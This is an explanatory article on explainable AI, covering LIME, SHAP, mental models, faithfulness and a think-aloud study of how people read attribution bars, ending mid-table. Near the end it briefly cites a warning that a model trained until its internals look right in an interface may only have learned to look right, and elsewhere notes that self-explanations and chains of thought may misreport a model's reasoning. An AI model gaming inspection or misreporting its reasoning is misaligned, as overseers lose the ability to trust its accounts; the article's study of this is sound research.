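# Explanations as Shared Reasoning Between People and Predictive Models

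## What are explanations, mental models and faithfulness?

A predictive model is a trained system that maps an input to an output, such as a film review to "positive" or "negative", a patient's record to a diagnosis, or a question to a paragraph of text. Some predictive models are small enough to write out on a page. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, contain billions of learned numbers, so nobody can follow their arithmetic by reading it. Researchers in explainable AI, also known as interpretability, build methods that supply an explanation along with the output. The explanation may highlight the words that mattered most or give reasons in a few sentences.

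People use these explanations to decide whether to accept an output, to find faults in a model and to guess what it will do next. We can treat an explanation as a report on the model and judge it by its accuracy. We can also treat it as one step in reasoning that a person and a model do together, and then what the person infers from it matters too. Both views rely on the same few concepts, and a very small example can introduce most of them.

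### A film review and its highlight

Take the review "Slow at first, but moving and never dull." Take also a classifier of the simplest kind, which stores one fixed score for each word, adds up the scores of the words in a review, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero and "negative" if it is below. Suppose that training on old reviews produced these scores:

| Word | Score |
|---|---|
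| moving | +2.0 |
| slow | −1.0 |
| never | −0.2 |
| dull | −1.5 |
| at, first, but, and | 0 |
| Total | −0.7 |

The output is "negative", which is wrong because the reviewer liked the film. The table shows where the error came from. Each score is that word's contribution to the total, so the scores are already a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how far it pushed the model towards or away from its output. Colouring "moving" green and "slow" and "dull" red, with stronger colour for larger numbers, produces a highlight. The deep red on "dull" shows the fault, which is that the classifier subtracted 1.5 for that word regardless of the "never" in front of it.

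*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) distinguishes signed attribution from feature importance, which keeps only the scores that favour the output and sets the rest to zero. If the output is "negative", an importance display would mark "dull", "slow" and "never" and leave "moving" unmarked.

If the classifier is instead a neural network that has learned to handle negation, it might score the review +1.0 without "never" and "dull", +1.0 with only "never" added, −0.5 with only "dull" added, and +2.0 with both. Adding "dull" then changes the score by −1.5 when "never" is absent and by +1.0 when it is present. Both are correct measures of the word's contribution, and the network stores no figure that would decide between them. In a non-linear model, the effect of one word depends on the others, so anyone who wants a single number per word has to choose a rule for dividing up a joint effect.

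One response is to avoid such models. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. The "intrinsic" camp holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while the "post-hoc" camp trains the model first and computes explanations afterwards. The word-scoring classifier would suit the first camp. Most neural networks called intrinsically interpretable fit it less clearly, because their designers usually constrain only one component and leave the rest opaque.

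### LIME and SHAP

The two best-known post-hoc methods for feature attribution use different rules to divide credit for a prediction among the input features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of them, LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate a complex one, and uses the surrogate's workings as the explanation.

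For the film review, the program makes a large number of copies with words deleted at random and runs every copy through the network. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that a copy with one word missing counts for more than a copy with six missing. Then it fits a linear word-scoring model to the network's outputs, using at most a set number of words. In symbols, it looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

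$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ the original review, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ a string of ones and zeros recording which words survived in that copy, $D$ a measure of distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of $g$ become the highlight. LIME never looks inside the network, which is why it works on any classifier.

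Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a problem in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME put much of the weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The surrogate is faithful at most near the input, and it may not be faithful even there. A linear surrogate cannot represent the combined effect of "never dull". If its coefficients matched the effect of each word on its own (0 and −1.5), it would give the full review −0.5, where the network gives +2.0. Any other pair of coefficients would give the wrong score for some other version of the review. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing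 the result to the user. They also note that no list of present and absent image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds the features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the output. Because that change depends on which features were added earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

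With the rest of the review held fixed, "never" and "dull" have only two orders. If "never" comes first, it adds 0 and "dull" then adds 1.0. If "dull" comes first, it takes away 1.5 and "never" then adds 2.5. The averages are +1.25 for "never" and −0.25 for "dull", and they sum to +1.0, exactly the amount by which the two words together raised the score. In general the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

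$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that excludes $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

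Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so SHAP uses the model's expected output given the known ones. Programs commonly approximate this by filling in the missing features with values from the data, as if the features were independent. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If "moving" has a weight of 2.0 and appears in one review in ten, its SHAP value in a review that contains it is 2.0 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8. For other models, the obstacle is the amount of computation. Twenty features already form more than a million groups, so practical versions estimate the average over groups from a sample.

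The Shapley rule is attractive because of a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that add up one number per feature, and require three things: the numbers plus a base value, for an input about which nothing is known, must sum to the model's output; absent features must get zero; and a feature whose contribution grows from one model to another must not lose credit. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME's usual weights do not, though Lundberg and Lee derived other weights that make its regression return Shapley values. However, the theorem holds only for a given treatment of absent features, and it doesn't make the numbers easy to read. The −0.25 for "dull" is the average of the word's effects in the two orders, −1.5 and +1.0, and matches neither. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite several experiments in which feature-based explanations made people's understanding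 or decisions worse.

### Explanations in words

Language models can also give a self-explanation, which is a verbal account of why they gave an answer. Asked why it labelled the review "positive", a model might write that the critic found the film moving and never dull. That is a good reason for the label, but it may not be what caused it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the model generates the account by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to information about that process.

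A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model generates the answer with that text as part of its input, so the text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, warns that a chain of thought still may not match the process behind the answer. Other self-explanations describe a state instead of a line of reasoning. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) gives the example "I'm uncertain".

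Other tools start from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few patterns from a large learned set, and researchers then work out what each pattern responds to. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain English. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which pair two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a description, the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. The descriptions are fluent and informative, but they also contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was processing, and more training does not reduce the rate of these errors.

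### Mental models

An explanation in any of these forms works by changing what somebody believes about the system. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for the internal picture of a system that a person uses to predict and explain what it does. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind runs "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts that his standard example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and geared shafts that predicts the tides correctly but looks nothing like the earth and the moon.

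Philip Johnson-Laird's book *Mental Models* (1983) turned the idea into a theory of reasoning. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases his definition of a mental model as an internal representation of an external reality that people construct to understand and reason about the world. Unlike Craik, Johnson-Laird wanted the structure of the representation to match the structure of what it represents as closely as possible. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) adds that each model stands for one possibility and tends to leave out what is false, and that people struggle when an inference requires more than about three models at once.

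Donald Norman based *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter published the same year as Johnson-Laird's book, on watching people use machines. His calculator users pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. Some called this superstition but kept doing it, because it took little effort and spared them from remembering how each calculator behaved. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people have a limited ability to "run" them. The models need not be accurate, but they have to work, and their purpose is prediction.

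Norman also insisted on distinguishing between the system, the conceptual model that a designer or teacher creates to represent it accurately, and the user's mental model. In the film example, the classifier is the system, the table of scores and the adding rule form a conceptual model, and the mental model is what a user believes after looking at a dozen highlights. The user's mental model may not match the conceptual model.

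In *Mental Models, Psychology of*, Gentner (2002) contrasts the two traditions: Johnson-Laird's models are temporary sketches in working memory, set up for an immediate problem, while the other tradition studies longer-lasting knowledge about a domain. The picture someone builds of a predictive model over weeks of use is of the second kind. A mental model can be wrong but still serviceable. In Gentner's example, some people treat a home thermostat like a tap and turn it far up to warm the house faster, when in most houses it only sets the temperature at which the furnace stops. The house still gets warm, but the fuel bill is higher than necessary.

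*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) also distinguishes functional models, which cover what a system does and how to use it, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. Somebody with a functional model of the word-scoring classifier might know that it usually labels enthusiastic reviews "positive". With a structural model, they would know that the classifier adds fixed scores and ignores word order, so they could work out that it will label "never slow, never dull" "negative" without having seen a similar case. The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. In one experiment that Gentner reports, people who had a causal model of a device diagnosed its malfunctions better than people who had learned only the operating procedure.

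### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation can fit a reader's expectations and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field its usual terms for this problem. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. The red mark on "dull" is faithful to the word-scoring classifier, but English readers would find it implausible. They would find a green mark across "never dull" more convincing, although it would misdescribe that classifier.

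Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings. People who need an explanation do not already understand the model's process, so they cannot tell whether the explanation matches it, and their ratings measure plausibility instead.

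Better decisions do not establish faithfulness either. A hypothetical system could highlight random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system reached its outputs.

So researchers test faithfulness on the model. In a common test called erasure, they delete the words that the highlight ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Deleting "dull" moves the word-scoring total from −0.7 to +0.8, which flips the output, as the highlight implies. The test is less reliable for a non-linear model, since any highlight with one score per word assumes that the words contribute independently. Many tests also assume that two models with the same outputs reason alike. Language models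 complicate this assumption because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes, a single language model can give different answers and self-explanations for the same input on different runs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model has to lose information, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two diverge. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

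Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tests. In forward simulation, the observer gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the observer also gets the output and says how the input would have to change to alter that output.

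Hase and Bansal (2020) revised both the forward simulation and counterfactual tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation reveals the answer, as a LIME display does when it includes the predicted probability, so they had people study explanations for some inputs and then predict outputs for others. For the counterfactual test, they edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's output on the edited version. For example, the film review could be shortened to "Slow at first, but moving." An ordinary reader would see that a compliment had been removed and have no reason to expect a more positive output. A reader who understood the highlight would add +2.0 and −1.0 and correctly predict that the output flips to "positive".

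People can often guess what a model will do from the input alone, so an observer may score well without any help from the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the observer predict twice, first from the original input, the original output and the edited input, and then with the explanation added. The explanation's effect is the gain in accuracy between the two predictions.

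It can be unclear what prediction a self-explanation supports. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model answers whether a monkey would outlive a human, and its explanation mentions a human lifespan of about 80 years. Observers might predict different answers about a tortoise because their background knowledge differs. The paper therefore asks annotators whether the explanation logically implies an answer to the new question, and excludes questions for which it implies none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer.

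## Why treat an explanation as part of shared reasoning rather than a report?

If we treat an explanation as a step in reasoning that a person and a model do together, we need to study what the person already knows as much as we study the model. An experimenter who treats the explanation as a report on the model would instead see differences in readers' knowledge as a nuisance to remove before measuring anything.

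The psychologist Denis Hilton described "to explain" as a verb with three places: someone explains something to someone. An accurate report stays accurate whoever reads it, so the report view has little use for the third place. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 social-science publications, Hilton's among them, and distinguished the finished explanation from the social process of getting somebody to understand it. The argument for shared reasoning starts from that process:

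1. The person and the model have different information.
2. An explanation is worth what the person can do with it.
3. What the person needs depends on their question and on what they already believe.
4. Explaining is therefore an exchange, in which the person's questions and knowledge help to determine what the explanation contains.

### What the person knows and the model doesn't

COMPAS is a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It combines more than 130 factors to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges know how serious the crime was and have to combine that with the score by hand, but Rudin thinks many may not realise the score leaves it out.

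The first premise clearly holds here. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, worked out how much depends on it. They looked at 32 earlier studies and found that every quantitative measure of people's understanding concerned at least one of three targets:

- The task decision boundary, $f$, gives each input its true label.
- The model decision boundary, $g$, gives each input the label that the model outputs.
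- Model error, $z$, marks the inputs on which the two disagree: $z(x) = 1$ if $f(x) \neq g(x)$, and 0 otherwise.

For the review "Slow at first, but moving and never dull", $f$ gives "positive" and the word-scoring classifier gives "negative", so $z$ is 1. English readers can see the error because they already know $f$. Chen and colleagues call this an emulation task, meaning the model imitates a judgement people can make themselves. Predicting rearrest is a discovery task, in which nobody involved knows the true label in advance.

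LIME, SHAP and most other methods compute an explanation from $g$ alone, without consulting the true labels. Suppose the review came from an imaginary dialect in which "never" means "extremely". The classifier would still subtract 1.5 for "dull", output "negative" and mark "dull" in red, but now it would be right. Somebody who can read neither English nor the dialect sees the same highlight in both cases, and cannot learn from it whether the output is correct. In symbols, the input $x$ and the model $g$ together fix the explanation $E$, so $E$ adds nothing about the true label $Y$:

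$$P(Y \mid x, g, E) = P(Y \mid x, g)$$

The same holds for model error. Chen and colleagues prove two theorems on this basis. When people cannot see the model's output, an explanation can improve their understanding of $g$. When they can see it, an explanation computed from $g$ alone cannot improve their understanding of $f$ or $z$ beyond what the output already provides. A person who knows nothing about the subject does best to accept every output, which makes the pair as accurate as the model. In a discovery task, complementary performance (a person and a model together being more accurate than either alone) is therefore impossible unless the person adds knowledge of the task.

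The theorems cover one input at a time and assume a perfectly rational reader. They also assume that the output is the best prediction the model can make, so the explanation contains no information about the right answer that the model hasn't already used. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation whenever its output is wrong, would help even an ignorant user, but only because its builder knew the true labels. Chen and colleagues recommend using true labels openly, by showing next to the highlight how often the model was right on labelled test cases when it relied on that feature. A confidence score also becomes evidence about errors once somebody has compared it with true labels.

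People can use their own knowledge to judge a model in two ways. They can judge relevance, which is whether the model used the right information. When LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", readers could spot the problem because they knew the word has nothing to do with religion. People can also judge mechanism, which is whether the model used the information in the right direction. Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely will doubt a model that predicts a higher risk for defendants because they have a degree.

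These judgements can be wrong. A model trained to detect fake hotel reviews gave weight to the word "Chicago", which a reader might dismiss as irrelevant. The word was a real clue, because the fake reviews in the training data were about Chicago hotels and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 American adults predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant saw a simulated model's prediction, with one of the two features highlighted. For 106 of them, the features were labeled only "A" and "B", so they couldn't use what they knew about income. This group agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the group that saw the real names. Half of the predictions contradicted the common belief that education matters more than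 age, so the lower figure reflects people overruling the model based on their own beliefs.

A narrower comparison isolates the effect of the highlight. Among the 70 participants who held that belief and also thought that income rises with both features, agreement with identical predictions fell from 90.71% to 83.57% when the highlight moved from education to age. The study used invented profiles and measured only agreement, so it is evidence that people's beliefs change how they use a highlight, but it does not show whether they use it well.

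### Accuracy and usefulness

Rudin describes a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, which highlight pixels in the image. One map marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", but they look almost the same. Both may correctly mark the region that the network relied on, but neither shows how the network used it. Rudin takes this as a reason to distrust saliency maps. It is also a good argument for the second premise, since an explanation can be accurate in what it shows and still give the reader nothing to act on.

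The premise fails if it means that usefulness can replace accuracy, as the punctuation highlights show. It is much easier to defend as a way of choosing among accurate explanations, by preferring the one that lets the person predict, check or correct more. This weaker version is still useful because a large network can have many different accurate explanations.

### Different questions, different answers

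Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If it labels a picture "bee" and somebody asks why it didn't choose "spider", the number of legs is a good answer, because bees have six and spiders have eight. If the person had expected "fly", a good answer would cite the stinger and the extra pair of wings instead, because flies also have six legs.

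Miller's survey found wide agreement that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the answer needs only the difference between two cases and can omit other causes. The contrast is obvious for the film classifier, which has only two labels, but an image classifier with a thousand labels has 999 possible contrasts for every output.

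Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes from a very long chain, and a considerate speaker skips whatever the listener already knows. Miller concludes that a program that explains every decision without being asked may become more distracting over time, as its users learn to predict it.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) reached a similar position through engineering work in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They built interactive displays for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by combining methods that researchers usually study separately. Feature visualisation generates a picture of what each internal detector responds to, such as a floppy ear. Attribution estimates how much each detector pushed the network towards a label such as "Labrador retriever". A user can compare two candidate labels, see which detectors contributed to each, and point at a detector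 to see where in the photograph it responded.

The network has tens of thousands of neurons, too many to show, so Olah and colleagues used matrix factorisation to merge those that act together into a few groups. Merging loses information, so the designer has to choose what to preserve. One grouping is best for showing what the network detected, another for showing what would change its output, and a third for showing what caused its current output. All three summarise the same network on the same photograph, and which one to show depends on the user's question.

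People in a company may bring different questions to the same model. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and identified three roles: model builders, breakers and consumers. They found that much of the work of making a model understandable consisted of colleagues in different roles comparing their mental models. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) therefore ask designers to settle who needs an explanation and what they need explained before deciding how to deliver it.

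### From a fitted answer to an exchange

The first three premises do not establish the fourth. A hospital could find out what its nurses usually ask and write a report that suits them well, without ever letting them reply. The argument also needs the premise that nobody can settle in advance what the question is, often not even the person who asks it.

Miller's arthropod program illustrates why an explanation might be better treated as part of shared reasoning than as a report. A user asks why a picture is labelled "spider" instead of "beetle" and learns that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how the program counted eight, how it learned that spiders have eight, and why it did not label the picture "octopus". The answer to the last question is that the program can only classify arthropods. This is a limit of the whole system, and no highlight on the picture would have revealed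 it. The user discovered it by asking a question that the earlier answers had prompted.

In a stronger version of the idea, the two sides construct the thing to be explained as they go. The explainer watches for signs of confusion and adjusts, and the listener's replies steer what comes next. Some evidence for this comes from ordinary conversation. Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych found that pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors in a joint task as pairs who could. Both partners were human and neither was explaining a model, so the result supports the premise only by analogy. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) likewise argues that systems need to be interactive because human explanation is social.

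People who use explanations at work have asked for something similar. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 practitioners for half an hour each. Fourteen were medical doctors who also did research and used explanations to understand diagnostic models. The other twelve were policy researchers who studied models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP.

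When asked what features explanations should have, 24 of the 26 interviewees brought up some form of dialogue before anyone suggested it. Twenty-five disliked being unable to hold a conversation with an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. Many imagined treating the model as a colleague they could ask for reasons. Twenty-three wanted a system that kept track of earlier questions, and 21 wanted one that answered in real time.

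These are wishes, and the study did not test whether dialogue would have improved anyone's understanding. Twenty-four of the 26 also complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was, and a defender of the report view would want them to ask about accuracy. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them, but most of them would have had trouble noticing a bad choice, because 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME and none understood any other method.

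A conversation can also leave all the authority with the system. In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026) objects that a system that explains itself, in a chat or otherwise, encourages users to receive its account instead of investigating. Benabdallah is designing an interface in which readers pick a word fragment, follow it through the layers of a small language model and write notes on what they find, much as medieval readers annotated manuscripts. The project has no results from users yet.

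### The case for a report

The report view starts from the fact that good reasoning from a false premise can lead to false conclusions. Any explanation simpler than the model is wrong somewhere, and Rudin argues that this undermines trust in all of it. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust it on any case. Even a surrogate that matched every output could misrepresent how the model produces them. Age and criminal record correlate with race in American crime data, so a surrogate that uses race could closely imitate a model that never does. Dialogue cannot fix this, because the person would only be asking more questions about the surrogate rather than the model.

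Rudin recommends using a model that people can read. A list of three rules based on age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Such a model is its own report, so there is little question of whether the report matches what the model computes.

In public decisions, a defendant, a defence lawyer, a judge and an outside auditor also need to argue about the same explanation. If each has a private conversation with a system, they may come away with different reasons for the same decision, and none can check what the others heard. Dhar and colleagues favour fitting explanations to their audience, but they list obscured accountability among the risks.

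Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations matters even more when a designer shapes the explanation to suit the listener. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and worries that judging explanations by people's responses will build people's biases into them. Miller's survey includes an example of such a bias from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. People preferred the single disease unless the figures they had been given made the combination much more likely. Miller suggests that simpler explanations may therefore build more trust than likelier ones, but a designer who follows that suggestion is choosing explanations for their effect on the listener.

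### How good are the replies?

A defender of shared reasoning can accept that an explanation must be accurate but deny that accuracy is enough. Whether a deliberate simplification may be false in detail is a separate dispute. The husky and flute examples support this position, and the theorems support it more generally, since even a faithful highlight cannot reveal an error to someone with no knowledge to add. Rudin's case for readable models also depends partly on what the reader adds. She points out that if COMPAS were transparent, a judge could see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. The judge could then share in the reasoning by combining an accurate report of the model with what they know about the crime.

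Jacovi and Goldberg, whose work supplies much of the case for the report view, have moved partly toward treating explanations as shared reasoning. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". A highlight can correctly describe what caused an output, yet readers may attribute a different decision process to the model because they interpret the highlight as they would a person's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for explanations that are faithful and also match what people will take them to mean. Olah and colleagues set a similar standard for their displays, which should not lead users to wrong conclusions that the displays don't explicitly state.

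The call for readable models also has limits. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and past convictions, and she concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested. Researchers once gave that label to attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weigh words against one another, but later studies cast doubt on whether attention weights faithfully explain outputs.

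A conversational explanation can meet the demand for a common object if every answer comes from a test anyone can repeat. Lakkaraju and colleagues sketch a conversation in which a user is surprised that living in a city raises the predicted risk of lung cancer. The system changes that one feature for 15 patients, and the prediction flips for four of them. A second user who runs the same test on the same model will get the same result. If the system also keeps a record of the questions and answers, an auditor can inspect the whole exchange.

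The persuasion objection is harder to answer. One reply is that the user may choose to ask how bees differ from flies, but the program's features determine the answer. The rules of conversation that Miller takes from the philosopher Paul Grice support this reply, since they require speakers to be relevant but also forbid them to say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. The reply works for the arthropod program but less well for a language model's explanation of itself, because no separate calculation determines what the answer should be. Olah and colleagues warn of a related danger, that if developers train a model until its internal workings look right in an interface, it may have learned only to look right.

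### Audit, decision support and learning

The report view best fits the work of an auditor, who needs to know whether a model's outputs and errors comply with the law and has to convince people who took no part in the investigation. It also fits a rejected loan applicant who wants to appeal and needs something to show a third party. Both may still need answers to contrastive questions, such as why the bank refused this applicant and accepted a similar one, but the answers must not depend on who is asking.

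Treating an explanation as part of shared reasoning suits decision support. A doctor looking at a model's diagnosis mainly wants to know what is wrong with the patient, and Chen and colleagues' result implies that a highlight can help only by connecting with something the doctor knows. A useful explanation therefore raises points the doctor can check. Experiments have given mixed results on how often this makes the doctor and model more accurate together.

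Somebody learning how a model behaves will also do better with an exchange, because each answer changes what they need next. Teachers call this temporary, adjustable support scaffolding, and they withdraw it as the learner improves. Learning about the world from a model requires evidence from outside the model as well. A reader puzzled by "Chicago" could ask the system for other reviews that contain the word and might work out the theory about invented stays. But the model was trained on reviews of Chicago hotels, so the reader can't use anything computed from it to find out whether the theory holds for other cities, and would have to collect reviews from those cities.

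## How do people work out what a model will do from highlighted features?

Readers have to do most of the reasoning themselves when an explanation only highlights features. For example, someone told that a classifier gave weight to a wine's alcohol content still has to work out how it will label the next wine. People do this in several ways, some much more effective than others.

For *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 university students to think aloud while predicting a classifier's outputs. In the wine task, the screen listed five measurements (alcohol, sulphates, sulphur dioxide, pH and "vinegar taint", or acetic acid), and the classifier labelled each wine Type 1 or Type 2. The students predicted the label from the measurements alone, predicted again if the session included explanations, and then saw the classifier's output. They did this ten times in each of two sessions, which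 used different displays.

One display had no explanation. Another showed feature importance as unsigned bars, only for the measurements that supported the output, and did not show which label the output was. The last showed signed attributions, with a colour for each label.

### Four ways of reading the bars

Students who saw no bars tracked a fixed set of features. One guessed that vinegar taint mattered and ignored most of the other measurements. Another decided from a single earlier wine that pH was unimportant.

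With unsigned bars, some students recalled earlier wines that matched the current one on its salient features, meaning those with the longest bars. One saw that alcohol and sulphates had the longest bars, remembered an earlier wine with similar values for both, and predicted the same label. The features they compared could change from one wine to the next.

Other students added up the evidence. Unsigned bars showed them how much each feature contributed, and they relied on memory for which type it favoured. One had learned that low sulphates pointed to Type 1 and high sulphates to Type 2, but still chose Type 1 for a wine high in sulphates because the other bars together seemed to outweigh that one. Everyone who saw signed bars ended up adding, since the colours showed the direction. They usually looked at the longest bars and considered the short ones only when the result was close. One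 student counted the bars on each side.

A few students matched wines by importance scores alone and ignored the measurements. One concluded that a wine was Type 1 whenever vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol. This is a mistake because the length of a bar depends on the measurement behind it. If high alcohol pushes the classifier towards Type 2 and low alcohol towards Type 1, a very strong wine labelled Type 2 and a very weak wine labelled Type 1 will both have a long alcohol bar. Their bars can look identical, so students need the alcohol reading to tell the wines apart. The shortcut can still work fairly often if a long vinegar taint bar happens to go with Type 1 in most of the wines.

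Some students stopped using the bars. One had relied on them heavily but found that predictions based on them were "sometimes" wrong, and went back to tracking a fixed set of features.

### Adding up five bars

Adding is easy when most of the evidence points the same way. Take a wine with scores of +0.6 for alcohol, +0.1 for sulphates, +0.1 for pH, −0.5 for sulphur dioxide and −0.4 for vinegar taint. Positive scores favour Type 2 and negative scores favour Type 1. Assume a zero baseline, so that the classifier's total starts at zero before any measurement counts. The scores sum to −0.1, and the output is Type 1. Several natural shortcuts give the wrong answer:

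| What the reader does | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the longest bar | +0.6 | Type 2 |
| Counts the bars | three against two | Type 2 |
| Adds the two longest bars | +0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | Type 2 |
| Adds the three longest bars | +0.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.3 | Type 1 |
| Adds all five bars | −0.1 | Type 1 |

The baseline also affects the output. If it were +0.2, the total would be +0.1 and the output would be Type 2, even though the five bars on the screen would be the same.

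An unsigned display of this wine would contain only two bars, 0.5 for sulphur dioxide and 0.4 for vinegar taint, because the other three measurements count against the output. Leaving those three out makes the output easier to predict, since a reader who remembers that these levels of sulphur dioxide and vinegar taint favour Type 1 will get the answer right without weighing the alcohol. But that reader won't know that the decision was close, or that a slightly higher alcohol score would have reversed it.

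### A model of the reader's memory

Most of these strategies depend on remembering earlier cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues therefore built a computer model of the reader from instance-based learning, a psychological theory in which people decide by recalling similar experiences. The simulated reader works as follows:

1. It stores each training case with the label that the classifier gave.
2. Stored cases fade. A case seen $\Delta t$ ago has activation $A = -\lambda \ln \Delta t$, where $\lambda$ sets the speed of forgetting.
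3. The reader can recall a case only if its activation is at least $\rho$, the retrieval threshold.
4. Each recalled case gets a weight that is larger if the case is recent and similar to the new one.
5. The recalled cases vote, and each label's share of the total weight is the probability that the reader predicts it.

In symbols, the weight of an old case $x'$ when the reader looks at a new case $x$, and the resulting probability of label $y$, are

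$$S(x,x') = e^{-\alpha d(x,x') + A}, \qquad P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{x' \text{ with label } y} S(x,x')}{\sum_{x'} S(x,x')}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two cases and $\alpha$ is how sharply the reader discounts cases that differ. The sums cover only the cases the reader can recall. Bin Rawshan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, following earlier work on memory, so a case four times as old counts half as much.

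Suppose a reader has seen three wines that resemble the new one, and take $\alpha = 10$ and $\rho = -2$:

| Remembered wine | Label | Time since seen | Distance | Activation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Type 2 | 4 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.184 |
| B | Type 1 | 16 | 0.05 | −1.39 | 0.152 |
| C | Type 1 | 100 | 0.02 | −2.30 | below threshold |

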